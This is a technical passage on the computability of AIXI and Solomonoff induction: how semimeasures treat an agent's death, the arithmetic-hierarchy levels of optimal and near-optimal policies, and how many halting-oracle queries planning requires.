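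This sets the value of death to zero, whatever the other rewards are. Suppose one action certainly ends the interaction and another pays 0.5 at every step. W is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the second value to −0.5 but leaves the first at 0, so the agent now chooses to die. Under a probability measure, such a shift never changes which policy is best. Martin and colleagues show that, in general, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and at least one other action has a positive value, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

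An agent that has to learn its environment also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose the true environment has a 1% chance of ending at every step. AIXI's mixture also contains a normalised version, which gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps this relative weight is about 1/23,000 of its initial value. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying at the next step tends to zero along its own history, whatever the true probability. AIXI may still expect to die from an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

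Wyeth disputes the whole interpretation in an informal post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. Probability goes missing wherever a program stops producing output, which is most likely after histories with short descriptions. Many of these histories may have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. Conversely, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed and still predict further percepts that its actions could no longer affect. Wyeth sees the missing probability as a gap in the model, left by programs that fail to predict any further.

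Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develop this idea mathematically. The probability missing after a history could belong to any of the history's infinite continuations, so a semimeasure represents a whole set of probability measures, one for each way of filling the gaps. To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative utility u, it is

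∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

Suppose ν gives probability 0.6 to futures with utility 1 and 0.3 to futures with utility 0.2, and 0.1 is missing. However the missing probability is divided between these futures, utility is at least 0.2 with probability 1, and it is 1 with probability at least 0.6. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the worse futures gives the same number, because the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility over all ways of assigning the missing probability. An agent that maximises it chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest.

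If all rewards are non-negative and 0 is one of them, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals W. This is because the worst continuation of any history gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The two interpretations then lead to the same behaviour, and Lemma 21 applies under either.

They differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights are again 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Wyeth and Hutter calculate W for the policies that always take one action, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

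| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V: histories that end are worth nothing | 1 | 0 |
| W: no reward after the end | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral: the worst possible reward, 1, after the end | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation: the interaction never ends | 1 | 2 |

Changing the interpretation of the missing probability reverses the ranking. The policy from the last two rows is reckless if the missing probability is a real risk of death, and the policy from the first two is too cautious if it is only a gap in the model.

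Wyeth is not convinced that an agent should assume the worst about what it doesn't know, and sees more merit in Solomonoff's normalisation. One piece of evidence is that the normalised prior learns to predict the repeated bits in the partly adversarial sequences on which M fails. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that some pessimism is justified because an agent can't steer events it is ignorant about, so these will probably turn out worse than the ones it controls. This argument supports expecting mediocre results, but not the worst possible ones.

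### Utilities other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a number to every finite and infinite history. To calculate its expected value, they turn the semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure on both kinds of history, in which the probability of a finite history is the shortfall at that point. In the note *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes this work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

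They require the utility function to be continuous, so the distant future must matter less and less. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. V also violates the condition. In this framework, V assigns a utility of 0 to every finite history, including every finite beginning of an endless history that gives a reward of 1 at each step. The endless history itself has a utility of 1.

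An advantage of the Choquet integral is that it makes the optimal value at the start of the agent's life lower semicomputable if the utility function on infinite histories is non-negative and continuous, and both it and the environment's semimeasure are lower semicomputable. The reason is similar to the one for W. After each step, some level of utility is guaranteed whatever happens next, and this level can only rise as the history gets longer. The integral adds up these increases, each multiplied by the probability of reaching the history where it occurs. If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the increase at each step is the discounted reward.

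This can fail if one assigns utilities to finite histories in some other way. For the toy machine from the first section, with a utility of 1 if the sequence stops after 01 and 0 otherwise, the expected utility is M(01) − M(010) − M(011), which is 1/8. A program that approximates it might find the machine's inputs in the order 10, 110, 001, 0010, 0011. Its estimates would then be 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/8, which rise above the true value before falling to it. The value is still limit computable, but this method no longer approximates it from below. Negative rewards have a similar effect on W. If the sign of every reward is reversed, estimates for a fixed policy that only rose will only fall.

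As with forecasts from M, dividing by the probability of the history so far doesn't generally preserve lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip the division when it compares actions, since the denominator is the same for all of them. They also acknowledge that having a lower semicomputable value doesn't directly improve the known results on near-optimal versions of AIXI, which need only a limit-computable one.

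## Choosing the best action: ties, near-optimal policies and hardness proofs

An agent that can approximate the value of each action must still choose the one with the highest value, and ties can make this choice harder than approximating the values.

### Comparing two values

Suppose an agent observes n ones followed by a zero, and then chooses between two actions, α and β. If program number n halts after k steps and prints 0, α brings a reward of 1 at the kth step from the choice. If the program halts after k steps and prints 1, β brings that reward instead. There are no other rewards. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the better action is worth 2^(−k) and the other nothing. If program n never halts, both are worth nothing.

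Both values are computable to any accuracy, because running program n for k steps leaves an uncertainty of at most 2^(−k). If α is better than β, this calculation eventually shows it, so "Is α better than β?" is a Σ⁰₁ question. "Are α and β equally good?" is a Π⁰₁ question, because they are equally good exactly when neither is better.

Either action is optimal in a tie, but the agent can't distinguish a tie from a difference it has not found yet. Suppose some program always made an optimal choice here. We could then write a second program that determines its own number n, by a standard technique, and computes which action the first program chooses after n ones and a zero. The second program prints 1 if that action is α and 0 if it is β. Since the second program halts, the rejected action has positive value and the chosen action has none, so the first program's choice was not optimal.

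Exact optimal choice can therefore be uncomputable even when the environment and the values are computable, and no tie-breaking rule helps. The problem disappears if the agent accepts a small loss, such as 0.01. It can then run program n for seven steps and choose either action if the program has not halted by then.

### From values to policies

Leike and Hutter prove in Theorem 8 of *On the Computability of AIXI* that if an environment's optimal value function is Δ⁰ₙ, then some optimal policy for that environment is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. The proof breaks ties by fixing an order of preference among the actions. If α comes before β, the policy chooses β when its value is strictly greater and α otherwise.

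For limit-computable values (n = 2), β has the greater value exactly when there are a margin and a stage after which every estimate for β exceeds the one for α by at least that margin. This condition is a "there is" followed by a "for all", so choosing β is Σ⁰₂ and choosing α is Π⁰₂. An oracle for Σ⁰₂ questions can decide both, so the policy is Δ⁰₃. With more actions, the policy compares every pair and is still Δ⁰₃.

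These results classify policies only at Δ levels. An agent with finitely many actions chooses one exactly when it rejects all the others, so any policy that is Σ⁰ₙ or Π⁰ₙ is also Δ⁰ₙ.

An anytime algorithm that outputs the action with the higher current estimate eventually settles on the better action if the values differ, but it may never settle if they are equal. For example, suppose both values are 0.5, the estimate for β is always 0.5, and the estimate for α at stage k is 0.5 + 1/k when k is odd and 0.5 − 1/k when k is even. The estimates converge, but the output alternates between α and β forever.

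### Near-optimal policies

An ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of the best possible value after every history. According to Theorem 11 in the same paper, if the optimal value function is Δ⁰ₙ, some ε-optimal policy is also Δ⁰ₙ. This is one level below the exactly optimal policy from Theorem 8.

For limit-computable values, a machine with a halting oracle can check whether any later estimate will differ from the current one by ε/2 or more. It computes further estimates until this is false for every action, then chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the policy is Δ⁰₂. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds each action's value to the smallest multiple of ε/2 that is less than ε/2 away from it, and breaks ties between the rounded values by the order of preference.

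Either way, the value of the chosen action is less than ε below the best, provided that all later choices are optimal. But the agent uses the same policy for later choices, so the losses can add up. Suppose the agent can either start collecting a reward of 0.97 at every step or wait one step and face the same choice again. With geometric weights and γ = 0.99, starting now is worth 0.97 and starting a step later is worth 0.9603. For ε = 0.1, the proof's procedure rounds both values to 0.95. If waiting comes first in the order of preference, the agent waits forever. Each wait alone loses less than 0.01, but the policy is worth 0 instead of 0.97.

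Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, the manuscript of a journal article that appeared in 2018, repeat this proof, as does Leike in his thesis. For the recursive value function W, which counts every reward received, the theorem is still true, because the proof can be repaired by reducing the tolerance over time. Let δ(t) be the tolerance at step t, and let L(t) be the most that the policy can lose from step t onwards. W gives the value at the next step a weight of Γ(t+1)/Γ(t), so

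L(t) ≤ δ(t) + Γ(t+1)/Γ(t) · L(t+1).

Applying this repeatedly gives

L(t) ≤ δ(t) + Γ(t+1)/Γ(t) · δ(t+1) + Γ(t+2)/Γ(t) · δ(t+2) + …

None of the ratios exceeds 1, so L(t) is at most the sum of the tolerances from step t onwards. If δ(t) = ε · 2^(−t), the tolerances add up to ε over the agent's lifetime, and the total loss is less than ε because each choice loses strictly less than its tolerance. The tolerances are computable, so the policy stays at the same level.

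This calculation is not in either paper or the thesis. Leike and Hutter observe that ε may shrink to zero at any computable rate without raising the level, and conclude that settling for ε-optimal policies is not very restrictive. However, the rate matters if the tolerance applies to each choice separately. With γ(t) = 1/t², delaying a steady reward by one step at step t loses less than 1/t of its value. A tolerance of 1/√t shrinks to zero but would still allow the agent to delay forever.

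The repair does not work for the iterative value function V, which counts only futures that never end. Under V, a later choice can cancel earlier rewards. Suppose the agent certainly receives a reward of 1 at step 1 and chooses between two actions at step 2. Action α has a 50% chance of ending the interaction immediately and otherwise pays 1 at every step, while β pays 0.4 at every step. With the halving weights, α is better when evaluated at step 2, by 0.5 to 0.4. When evaluated at step 1, where the first reward still counts, planning to choose β is better, by 0.7 to 0.5. Any policy therefore loses at least 0.1 at one of the two steps, so no ε-optimal policy exists for ε = 0.1. Results about V make sense only for an agent that chooses again at each step, picking the action with the highest V.

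### Levels for each kind of agent

The table combines Leike and Hutter's upper and lower bounds. Each Δ entry is an upper bound, meaning that some suitable policy is at that level. A policy is hard for a class of questions, such as Σ⁰₁, if a program can turn every question in the class into a history after which the policy's action gives the answer.

| Agent's environment | Value function | Future | Exact choice | ε-optimal choice |
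|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, computable measure | V or W | fixed or infinite | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| Known, lower semicomputable | V | infinite | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| Known, lower semicomputable | V | fixed | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Known, lower semicomputable | W | fixed or infinite | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | V | infinite | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
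| Universal mixture (AIXI) | V | fixed | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | W | fixed or infinite | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |

The first row also requires a computable discount function. The upper bounds hold for every environment of the given kind and, for AIXI, for every universal machine. The hardness results show only that the problem is this hard for at least one environment when the environment is known, and for at least one universal machine in the case of AIXI.

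If the lifetime is a single fixed number, only finitely many histories matter, and a program could store the right action for each. The entries for fixed futures therefore refer to policies that take the lifetime as an extra input.

Using W instead of V lowers the upper bounds by one level when the future is infinite, and accepting ε-optimal choices lowers them by one level in every case. An agent that does both has an anytime algorithm even if its environment is only lower semicomputable, but the hardness entries show that it can't in general have an ordinary program.

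### Why no AIXI is computable

Theorem 14 states that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. The proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors, except that the adversary chooses rewards instead of bits. If some program computed AIXI's actions, one could use it to define an environment μ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent has always acted as the program would, and reward 1 at every step from the first departure onwards. This μ would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture ξ.

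If AIXI acts in μ, it follows the program by assumption and receives reward 0 forever. Hutter proved that the value ξ assigns to any policy converges to the policy's true value along the history the policy produces. AIXI's expected reward therefore tends to 0 and falls below w at some step.

Departing from the program at that step has value 1 in μ, because every reward from then on is 1. The current weight of μ is w divided by the probability that ξ assigned to the history, since μ assigned that history probability 1. The divisor is at most 1, so the current weight is at least w, and departing has value at least w under ξ. AIXI's own action has value less than w, so it is not optimal, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

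If w is 2^(−1000), the contradiction appears only when AIXI's expected reward falls below 2^(−1000). The proof therefore doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal policy for a fixed ε, because such a policy may forgo a gain as small as w. If the permitted loss shrinks to zero, it eventually falls below w, and the same argument applies. So no program can compute a policy with tolerances of ε · 2^(−t), whatever the universal machine, although such a policy can have an anytime algorithm under W.

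### Near-optimal AIXI and the halting problem

Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture to get a lower bound for a fixed ε. Their Theorem 17 states that for some universal machine and some ε, every ε-optimal policy for AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hard.

For any universal mixture ξ, we can define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ until the agent has observed some ones followed by a zero. The number of ones specifies a program. From then on, action α gives reward 1/2 at every step. If the program halts, action β gives reward 1 at every step; otherwise, β ends the interaction. The environment ν is lower semicomputable because we can run the program and assign probability to β's rewards only when it halts.

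The new mixture is ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ. It is universal because it includes ξ, and with it every lower semicomputable environment, at a positive weight. Values under ξ are between 0 and 1, so the ξ part can favour the wrong action by at most ⅛. If the program halts,

value of β − value of α ≥ ½ · 1 − ½ · ½ − ⅛ · 1 = ⅛.

If it never halts,

value of α − value of β ≥ ½ · ½ − ½ · 0 − ⅛ · 1 = ⅛.

With ε = 1/9, an ε-optimal policy can lose at most 1/9, which is less than 1/8, so it has to choose β exactly when the program halts. Anyone who could compute such a policy could solve the halting problem by giving it the right history and checking whether it chooses β.

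The gap is larger than 1/8. A value is conditional on the history so far, so the weights should be rescaled to add up to one. Since ν and ξ give the history the same probability, the ratio of their weights remains 4 to 1, and the conditional weights are 4/5 and 1/5. The difference in value is therefore at least 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5. Giving ν almost all the weight brings the difference close to 1/2. So for any ε below 1/2, the theorem holds for some universal mixture, even though values range only from 0 to 1.

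Theorem 18 uses the same design for V and an infinite future. Action β starts the test from the previous section, which runs a program on one input after another. Under V, β is worth 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, and α is still worth 1/2. An ε-optimal choice therefore decides a Π⁰₂ question, which no anytime algorithm can do in general. The proof does not work for W, because β can be the better action under W even if the program gets stuck on a distant input.

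### Hardness that depends on ties

Theorems 15 and 16 concern choosing an exactly optimal action in a known environment, and their proofs use ties directly. In the environment for Theorem 16, the agent again observes n ones and a zero before it chooses between α and β. The environment is a mixture of parts numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In every part, β gives reward 1 at every step. In part i, α also gives reward 1 at every step if program n halts on input i, and otherwise ends the interaction.

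The value of β is 1, and the value of α is the total weight of the inputs on which program n halts. If the program halts on every input except 20, α is worth 1 − 2^(−21). The two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input. If the agent breaks ties in favor of α, it chooses α in exactly these cases, so computing its policy requires answering a Π⁰₂ question.

Theorem 15 adds another quantifier by using V with an infinite future. Here α gives no reward, and β starts an endless series of checks, a different series in each part. It gives reward 1 at every step until a check gets stuck, which ends the interaction. Under V, a part contributes to β's value only if every check in its series eventually succeeds, so β's value is positive exactly when such a part exists. This is a Σ⁰₃ condition, and if α wins ties, the agent chooses β only when it is true.

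However, β is at least as good as α in both environments, so a policy that always chooses β after the zero is optimal and trivially computable. Leike and Hutter call the tie-breaking rule irrelevant and arbitrary. It doesn't affect the agent's reward, but it matters for these two theorems, which show only that one particular optimal policy is hard to compute.

One can construct an environment in which the rule for ties does not help, although neither paper does so. After n ones and a zero, α leads with probability a to a reward of 1 at every step, and β does so with probability b. Otherwise the interaction ends. Both probabilities are approximated from below, starting at 0, by running the nth program in a list of all candidate anytime algorithms for policies. Whenever the program's current guess for this history is α, b is raised slightly above a unless it is already higher. Whenever the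 guess is β, a is raised above b in the same way. The increases shrink fast enough to keep a and b below 1.

If the guesses settle on one action, the other has the higher value under W. For every anytime algorithm, there is therefore a history after which it fails to converge to an optimal action. Since a and b only rise, the environment is lower semicomputable. No exactly optimal policy for it is limit computable, however ties are broken.

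### What is known about exact AIXI

Theorem 18 of Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper shows that AIXI is not limit computable for V with an infinite future, on a universal machine built for the purpose. The paper's abstract states the result without these conditions. On other universal machines, Theorem 14 rules out a program that computes AIXI, but not an anytime algorithm.

For exact AIXI under W, the paper proves an upper bound of Δ⁰₃ and a lower bound of only Σ⁰₁-hardness. This lower bound is compatible with limit computability, because the halting problem is also Σ⁰₁-hard and has an anytime algorithm.

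The later versions do not close the gap. The journal manuscript adopts W as the standard definition and still states in its abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but its bounds for exact AIXI are again Δ⁰₃ and Σ⁰₁-hardness. The abstract also says that the lower bounds match the upper ones only "in most cases". Leike gives the same two bounds in his thesis and points out that the proof covering every universal machine applies only to exact choice, while the stronger result for ε-optimal choice depends on one particular machine.

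The manuscript leaves open how often AIXI faces a tie under V. The number of ties might be infinite for some universal mixtures and finite for others. If it is finite, a program could store a correct action for each history with a tie. For any other history, the program could compare increasingly accurate value estimates until it eventually identified the best action, so exact choice would be no harder than approximating the values.

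For some universal mixtures, a mirror-image construction seems to settle the question about ties and narrow the gap. Leike and Hutter flip outputs in a similar way in their proof about the measure mixture M̄, but they do not apply the idea to AIXI. The construction mixes two copies of ξ with equal weights. The second copy swaps the effects of α and β at the step immediately after the agent has observed some ones followed by a zero. Each action then has the effects of α in one copy and those of β in the other, so the two actions have equal values after each of these infinitely many histories.

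Suppose we add the environment from Theorem 16 to the mixture. Its rewards do not depend on anything the agent does after the choice, and the two copies of ξ still contribute equally to both actions. Any difference in value, even one as small as 2^(−1000), must therefore come from the added environment. If ties go to α, exact AIXI under W chooses α exactly when program n halts on every input, which makes exact AIXI Π⁰₂-hard. If we instead add the environment that defeats every anytime algorithm, exact AIXI under W is not limit computable, whatever the rule for ties.

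These arguments still depend on mixtures designed to produce ties or near-ties. For an arbitrary universal machine, they leave open whether exact AIXI under W is limit computable.

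## How strong an oracle the agent needs

Post's theorem lets us convert the known upper bounds into sufficient oracle strengths. A halting oracle is enough to compute any Δ⁰₂ function to any precision. Each further level may require an oracle one step stronger, so Δ⁰₃ may require a second-level oracle and Δ⁰₄ a third-level one.

| Task | Level | Oracle that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best action in a known, computable measure | Δ⁰₁ | none |
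| Best action in a known, computable measure | Δ⁰₂ | halting |
| Forecasts from M | Δ⁰₂ | halting |
| Near-best action for AIXI under W | Δ⁰₂ | halting |
| Forecasts from the measure mixture M̄ | Δ⁰₃ | second-level |
| Best action for AIXI under W | Δ⁰₃ | second-level |
| Near-best action for AIXI under V, infinite future | Δ⁰₃ | second-level |
| Best action for AIXI under V, infinite future | Δ⁰₄ | third-level |

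An agent that counts every reward it receives (W) and accepts a small loss can therefore plan with the same oracle it needs for prediction. It needs an oracle at least this strong on the universal machine that Leike and Hutter built for their Theorem 17, because any near-optimal policy there decides the halting problem. On other universal machines, a weaker oracle might be enough for near-optimal actions.

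A halting oracle also suffices for an agent with a stronger learning guarantee than AIXI's. AIXI may explore too little to overcome a bad prior, and then its rewards stay below what the environment offers. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds a component that seeks information, and its value converges, averaged over time, to the best possible value in every stochastically computable environment. BayesExp relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit computable, but Leike and Hutter describe a limit computable variant with the same type of guarantee.

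### Counting the calls

Leike and Hutter's papers classify these tasks but don't count queries. The derivation below uses their Lemma 21 to count them, which goes beyond their published results.

The value of an action a under W is N(a)/S. The numerator, N(a), is the expected discounted reward from a onwards multiplied by ξ(h), the probability that the universal mixture gives to the percepts so far. The denominator, S = Γ(t) · ξ(h), is the same for every action. The proof of Lemma 21 shows that a program can approximate N(a) from below. The agent can therefore determine whether N(a) exceeds a number q with a single halting query. It writes a program that computes rising estimates of N(a) and halts when one exceeds q, then asks the oracle whether this program halts.

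The program contains the entire search through possible futures, over longer and longer horizons, but the agent only has to write the program down, not run it. The program's text is fixed except for the history, the action and the threshold, which the agent fills in. The query therefore gets longer as the history does, but its length doesn't depend on the horizon.

Since values lie between 0 and 1, N(a) lies between 0 and S. Suppose for now that the agent knows S. Each question about the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so the agent can find an action's value to within ε by asking log₂(1/ε) questions, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, that is 7 questions per action, because 2⁷ = 128 is the smallest power of 2 above 100, and 14 questions for two actions. In general, the agent needs about |A| · log₂(1/ε) questions, where |A| is the number of actions.

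The agent can avoid most of these queries by asking about all the actions together. A program can approximate every N(a) in parallel and halt as soon as one exceeds q, so checking whether the best action's value exceeds q also takes only one halting query. If α is worth 0.60 and β is worth 0.57, for example, the answer is yes for any q below 0.60.

| Question | Threshold, as a share of S | Does either action exceed it? | Range left for the best value |
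|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | yes | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | no | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | no | 0.5938 to 0.6016 |

The agent then asks an eighth question, whether α exceeds 0.5938 of S. The answer is yes, so it chooses α. With more actions, the agent keeps halving the remaining set, each time asking whether some action in one half exceeds the last threshold that got a yes. The total is about log₂(1/ε) + log₂|A| calls, which for 1,000 actions is 17 instead of 7,000. If the answer is no at every threshold, the best value is below ε and any action will do.

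The agent does not know S, because it can approximate ξ(h) only from below. It needs S only to within a factor of two, which it can find by asking the oracle whether S exceeds 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then bisecting between the last no and the first yes. After a thousand steps of patternless binary percepts, k might be around 1,000, so doubling k takes 11 calls and the bisection takes 9. Knowing S only to within a factor of two adds one call to the search for the best value, so choosing between α and β takes 20 + 9 = 29 calls in all. A plain search with γ = 0.99 would cover about 10²⁷⁶ complete futures. At the next step the agent can start from the old k, since S never rises.

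Choosing between actions takes fewer questions than making a forecast. To get one conditional probability to within 0.01, the agent has to divide by the probability of the history, and accuracy to within a factor of two is no longer enough. With the same method, it needs 8 questions for the numerator and 7 more for the denominator, after the 20 that fix the scale. To choose between actions, it needs only the order of the numerators.

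These counts allow a loss of 0.01 at a single choice, and such losses can add up over many choices. With geometric discounting, a loss of δ at every choice adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ). To keep this total within 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the agent should reduce δ to 0.0001, which raises the number of questions per choice from 7 to 14. For γ = 0.999, a horizon ten times as long, it needs 17. The number of questions therefore grows only logarithmically with the horizon. For other discount functions, a tolerance of ε/(t(t + 1)) at step t keeps the total loss under W within ε. With ε = 0.01, this takes 20 questions at step 100.

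Exact choice under W takes a stronger oracle but fewer queries. A program with a halting oracle can search for a threshold that β's value exceeds and α's does not. Without knowing S, the agent can use one query to a second-level oracle to find out whether this search would ever succeed. It picks β if so and α if not. An agent with only a halting oracle can run the search itself, in both directions. If the values differ by 2^(−1000), it finds the better action after roughly a thousand queries per action, in addition to those that determine S. If the values are equal, the search never ends.

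### An oracle for M is a halting oracle

Suppose the agent instead has a perfect universal predictor, a device that returns M(x) to as many binary places as the agent requests. A halting oracle can find n places by bisection, using n questions. The converse, that the predictor can answer halting questions, is less obvious. Leike and Hutter don't discuss it, but it has a short proof.

To find out whether a program p halts, give it a self-delimiting code s, meaning one that no other code begins with. The universal machine has some fixed instruction u that makes it read a code, run the corresponding program, and print the code if that program halts. Let w = 2^(−|us|), where |us| is the combined length of u and s. If p halts, the input us contributes w to M(s). Otherwise it contributes nothing. The agent then proceeds as follows:

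1. It asks the predictor for M(s) to within w/4 and receives a number m.
2. It approximates M(s) from below, by running all programs in turn, until the estimate exceeds m − w/2. This must happen eventually, because the estimates converge to M(s), which is at least m − w/4.
3. It checks whether the input us has printed s yet. If so, p halts. If not, p never will.

The last step is safe because M(s) is at most m + w/4, so by then the estimate is less than ¾w below M(s) and can't still be missing a contribution of w. If u is 100 bits long and s is 20 bits long, then w is 2^(−120), and the predictor has to give M(s) to within 2^(−122).

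So the two oracles are equally strong on every universal machine. A device that returns only forecasts is just as strong, since M of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive symbols. Although M describes a sequence without actions, the M oracle can also decide questions about ξ, because those questions are about whether programs halt. In principle, then, an agent with a perfect Solomonoff predictor needs no other uncomputable help to be near-optimal under W.

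The argument relies on estimates of M never falling, so it doesn't carry over to the predictor in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, whose estimates can rise or fall. A halting oracle is enough to compute that mixture, but this doesn't settle whether the mixture could be used to decide halting.

### The wait

The second step of this procedure has no computable time limit. If p halts after T steps, the approximation can't count p's contribution before then, so the agent waits at least T steps. If a program could compute a limit on the wait for each p, we could run p for that long and decide whether it halts without an oracle.

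Access to M does not help an agent with limited time to plan in this way. Suppose, for example, that the planning question is whether α's numerator exceeds some threshold, and the answer is yes. The agent would have to wait at least until the search through futures had passed the threshold, and it could have run that search without a predictor.

The number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input, shows the same trade-off in an extreme form. *m-sophistication* (2010) states, for a close relative of Ω, that its first n + c bits determine whether each program shorter than n bits halts, where c is a constant. For n = 1,000, a little over a thousand bits determine the answers to about 10³⁰¹ halting questions. Finding those answers involves running all programs and adding up the weights of those that halt until the total agrees with the stored bits. Any short program still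 running at that point will never halt, since halting would push the total too high. An ordinary program could contain these bits and make no queries, but it would have to wait as long as the slowest halting program of that size takes to finish.

The wait isn't always necessary. With a variant of the bit-flipping machine from Leike and Hutter's proof about M̄, one can read the answer almost directly from M, though they don't draw this consequence. Given an input that starts with 1 and continues with a code s, the variant runs the program for s and prints 1s if the program halts. The ordinary programs cancel out as before, so the difference between M of the string 1s and M of its mirror image is 2^(−|1s|) if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each halting question therefore takes two calls to the predictor and a subtraction, so the 29 questions in the earlier example take 58 calls on this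 machine, with very little computation in between.

However, this method requires a very precise predictor. A planning question includes the whole history, so its code may be thousands of bits long, and the predictor must return M to at least that many binary places. A predictor with an error of one part in a million would be excellent for forecasting, but its error would be far too large for this method.

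On an arbitrary universal machine, an algorithm that can query M can still decide halting within some computable time limit. It computes in advance a finite list of questions of the form "Is M(x) above 2^(−k)?" and infers from the answers whether a given program halts. But a computable limit may be astronomically large, so this alone doesn't help a practical agent.

Some related oracles do not let a program decide halting quickly. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It has a "prefix" version, in which programs must be self-delimiting, and a "plain" version, in which they need not be. *Limits on the Computational Power of Random Strings* describes a universal machine that Muchnik and Positselsky constructed for the prefix version. With this machine, an oracle that indicates whether a string's complexity is below a given number does not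 let a program decide halting within any computable time limit. For the plain version, Milovanov (2026) answers Eric Allender's question in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, using an oracle that identifies the random strings, meaning those with no program shorter than themselves. Milovanov constructs a universal machine for which no polynomial-time program with this oracle decides halting, even though similar oracles make some very hard computable problems quick to solve, according to the survey *What Can You Do with an Oracle for the Random Strings?*.

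Two oracles can thus be equivalent in computability theory and still differ enormously in how much an agent can compute with them before a deadline. The flipped machine shows that, for an M oracle, this also depends on the choice of universal machine. People usually defend that choice by pointing out that it changes M by at most a constant factor, but this bound does not determine how quickly an agent can extract other information from M.

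### Learning with a weaker oracle

The equivalence with a halting oracle concerns the exact numbers that M assigns. An agent might care only about M's main virtue, that it learns every computable pattern, and a weaker oracle is enough for that.

Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, consider a learner that sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... of a computable function and keeps guessing which program produces them. Its guesses must eventually settle on one correct program. No ordinary program can do this for all computable functions. Adleman and Blum prove that doing so is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a given program halts on every input, and that both problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. A halting oracle is therefore sufficient, but so are some oracles that cannot decide halting.

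The oracles that suffice are called high. They can compute a function d that dominates every computable function, which means that d eventually exceeds each one and stays above it. The learner's main difficulty is that when a candidate program has matched the data so far but now prints nothing, it may be either slow or stuck. The learner uses d to set deadlines. It goes through all pairs of a program and a constant c, and keeps the first pair for which the program has produced each value f(k) seen so far within d(k) + c steps. A correct program's running time is itself a computable function, so d exceeds it from some point on, and a large enough c covers any earlier exceptions. Some pair therefore never fails, and the learner eventually settles on the first such pair.

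The same learner can predict the sequence by running its current candidate up to the deadline and forecasting the output, and from some point on it makes no more mistakes. So a device weaker than a halting oracle can learn to predict every computable sequence, even though it can't compute M. The learner's guarantee is worse than M's, because its errors depend on how large c has to be, and hence on how late d overtakes the running time of the sequence's program. The bound on M's errors depends only on the length of that program, however slow it is.

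Learning from random data requires an oracle of the same strength. Here the learner sees a sequence that is random for some computable probability measure and has to settle on a program for such a measure. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) shows that no ordinary program can do this in general, but that a program with a halting oracle can. That program gives each candidate a score that stays finite only if the candidate is a measure and the data look random under it, and then picks the candidate with the lowest score. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) sharpens this result by showing that a learner with an oracle can learn all computable measures if and only if the oracle is high.

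The oracle strength needed depends on whether the learner may make infinitely many queries. *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications* (2018) shows that an oracle is strong enough to learn every computable measure with finitely many queries if and only if, combined with a halting oracle, it can decide second-level halting questions. A halting oracle fails this condition, since combining it with itself adds nothing. A learner can still use it to learn every computable measure, but only with infinitely many queries.

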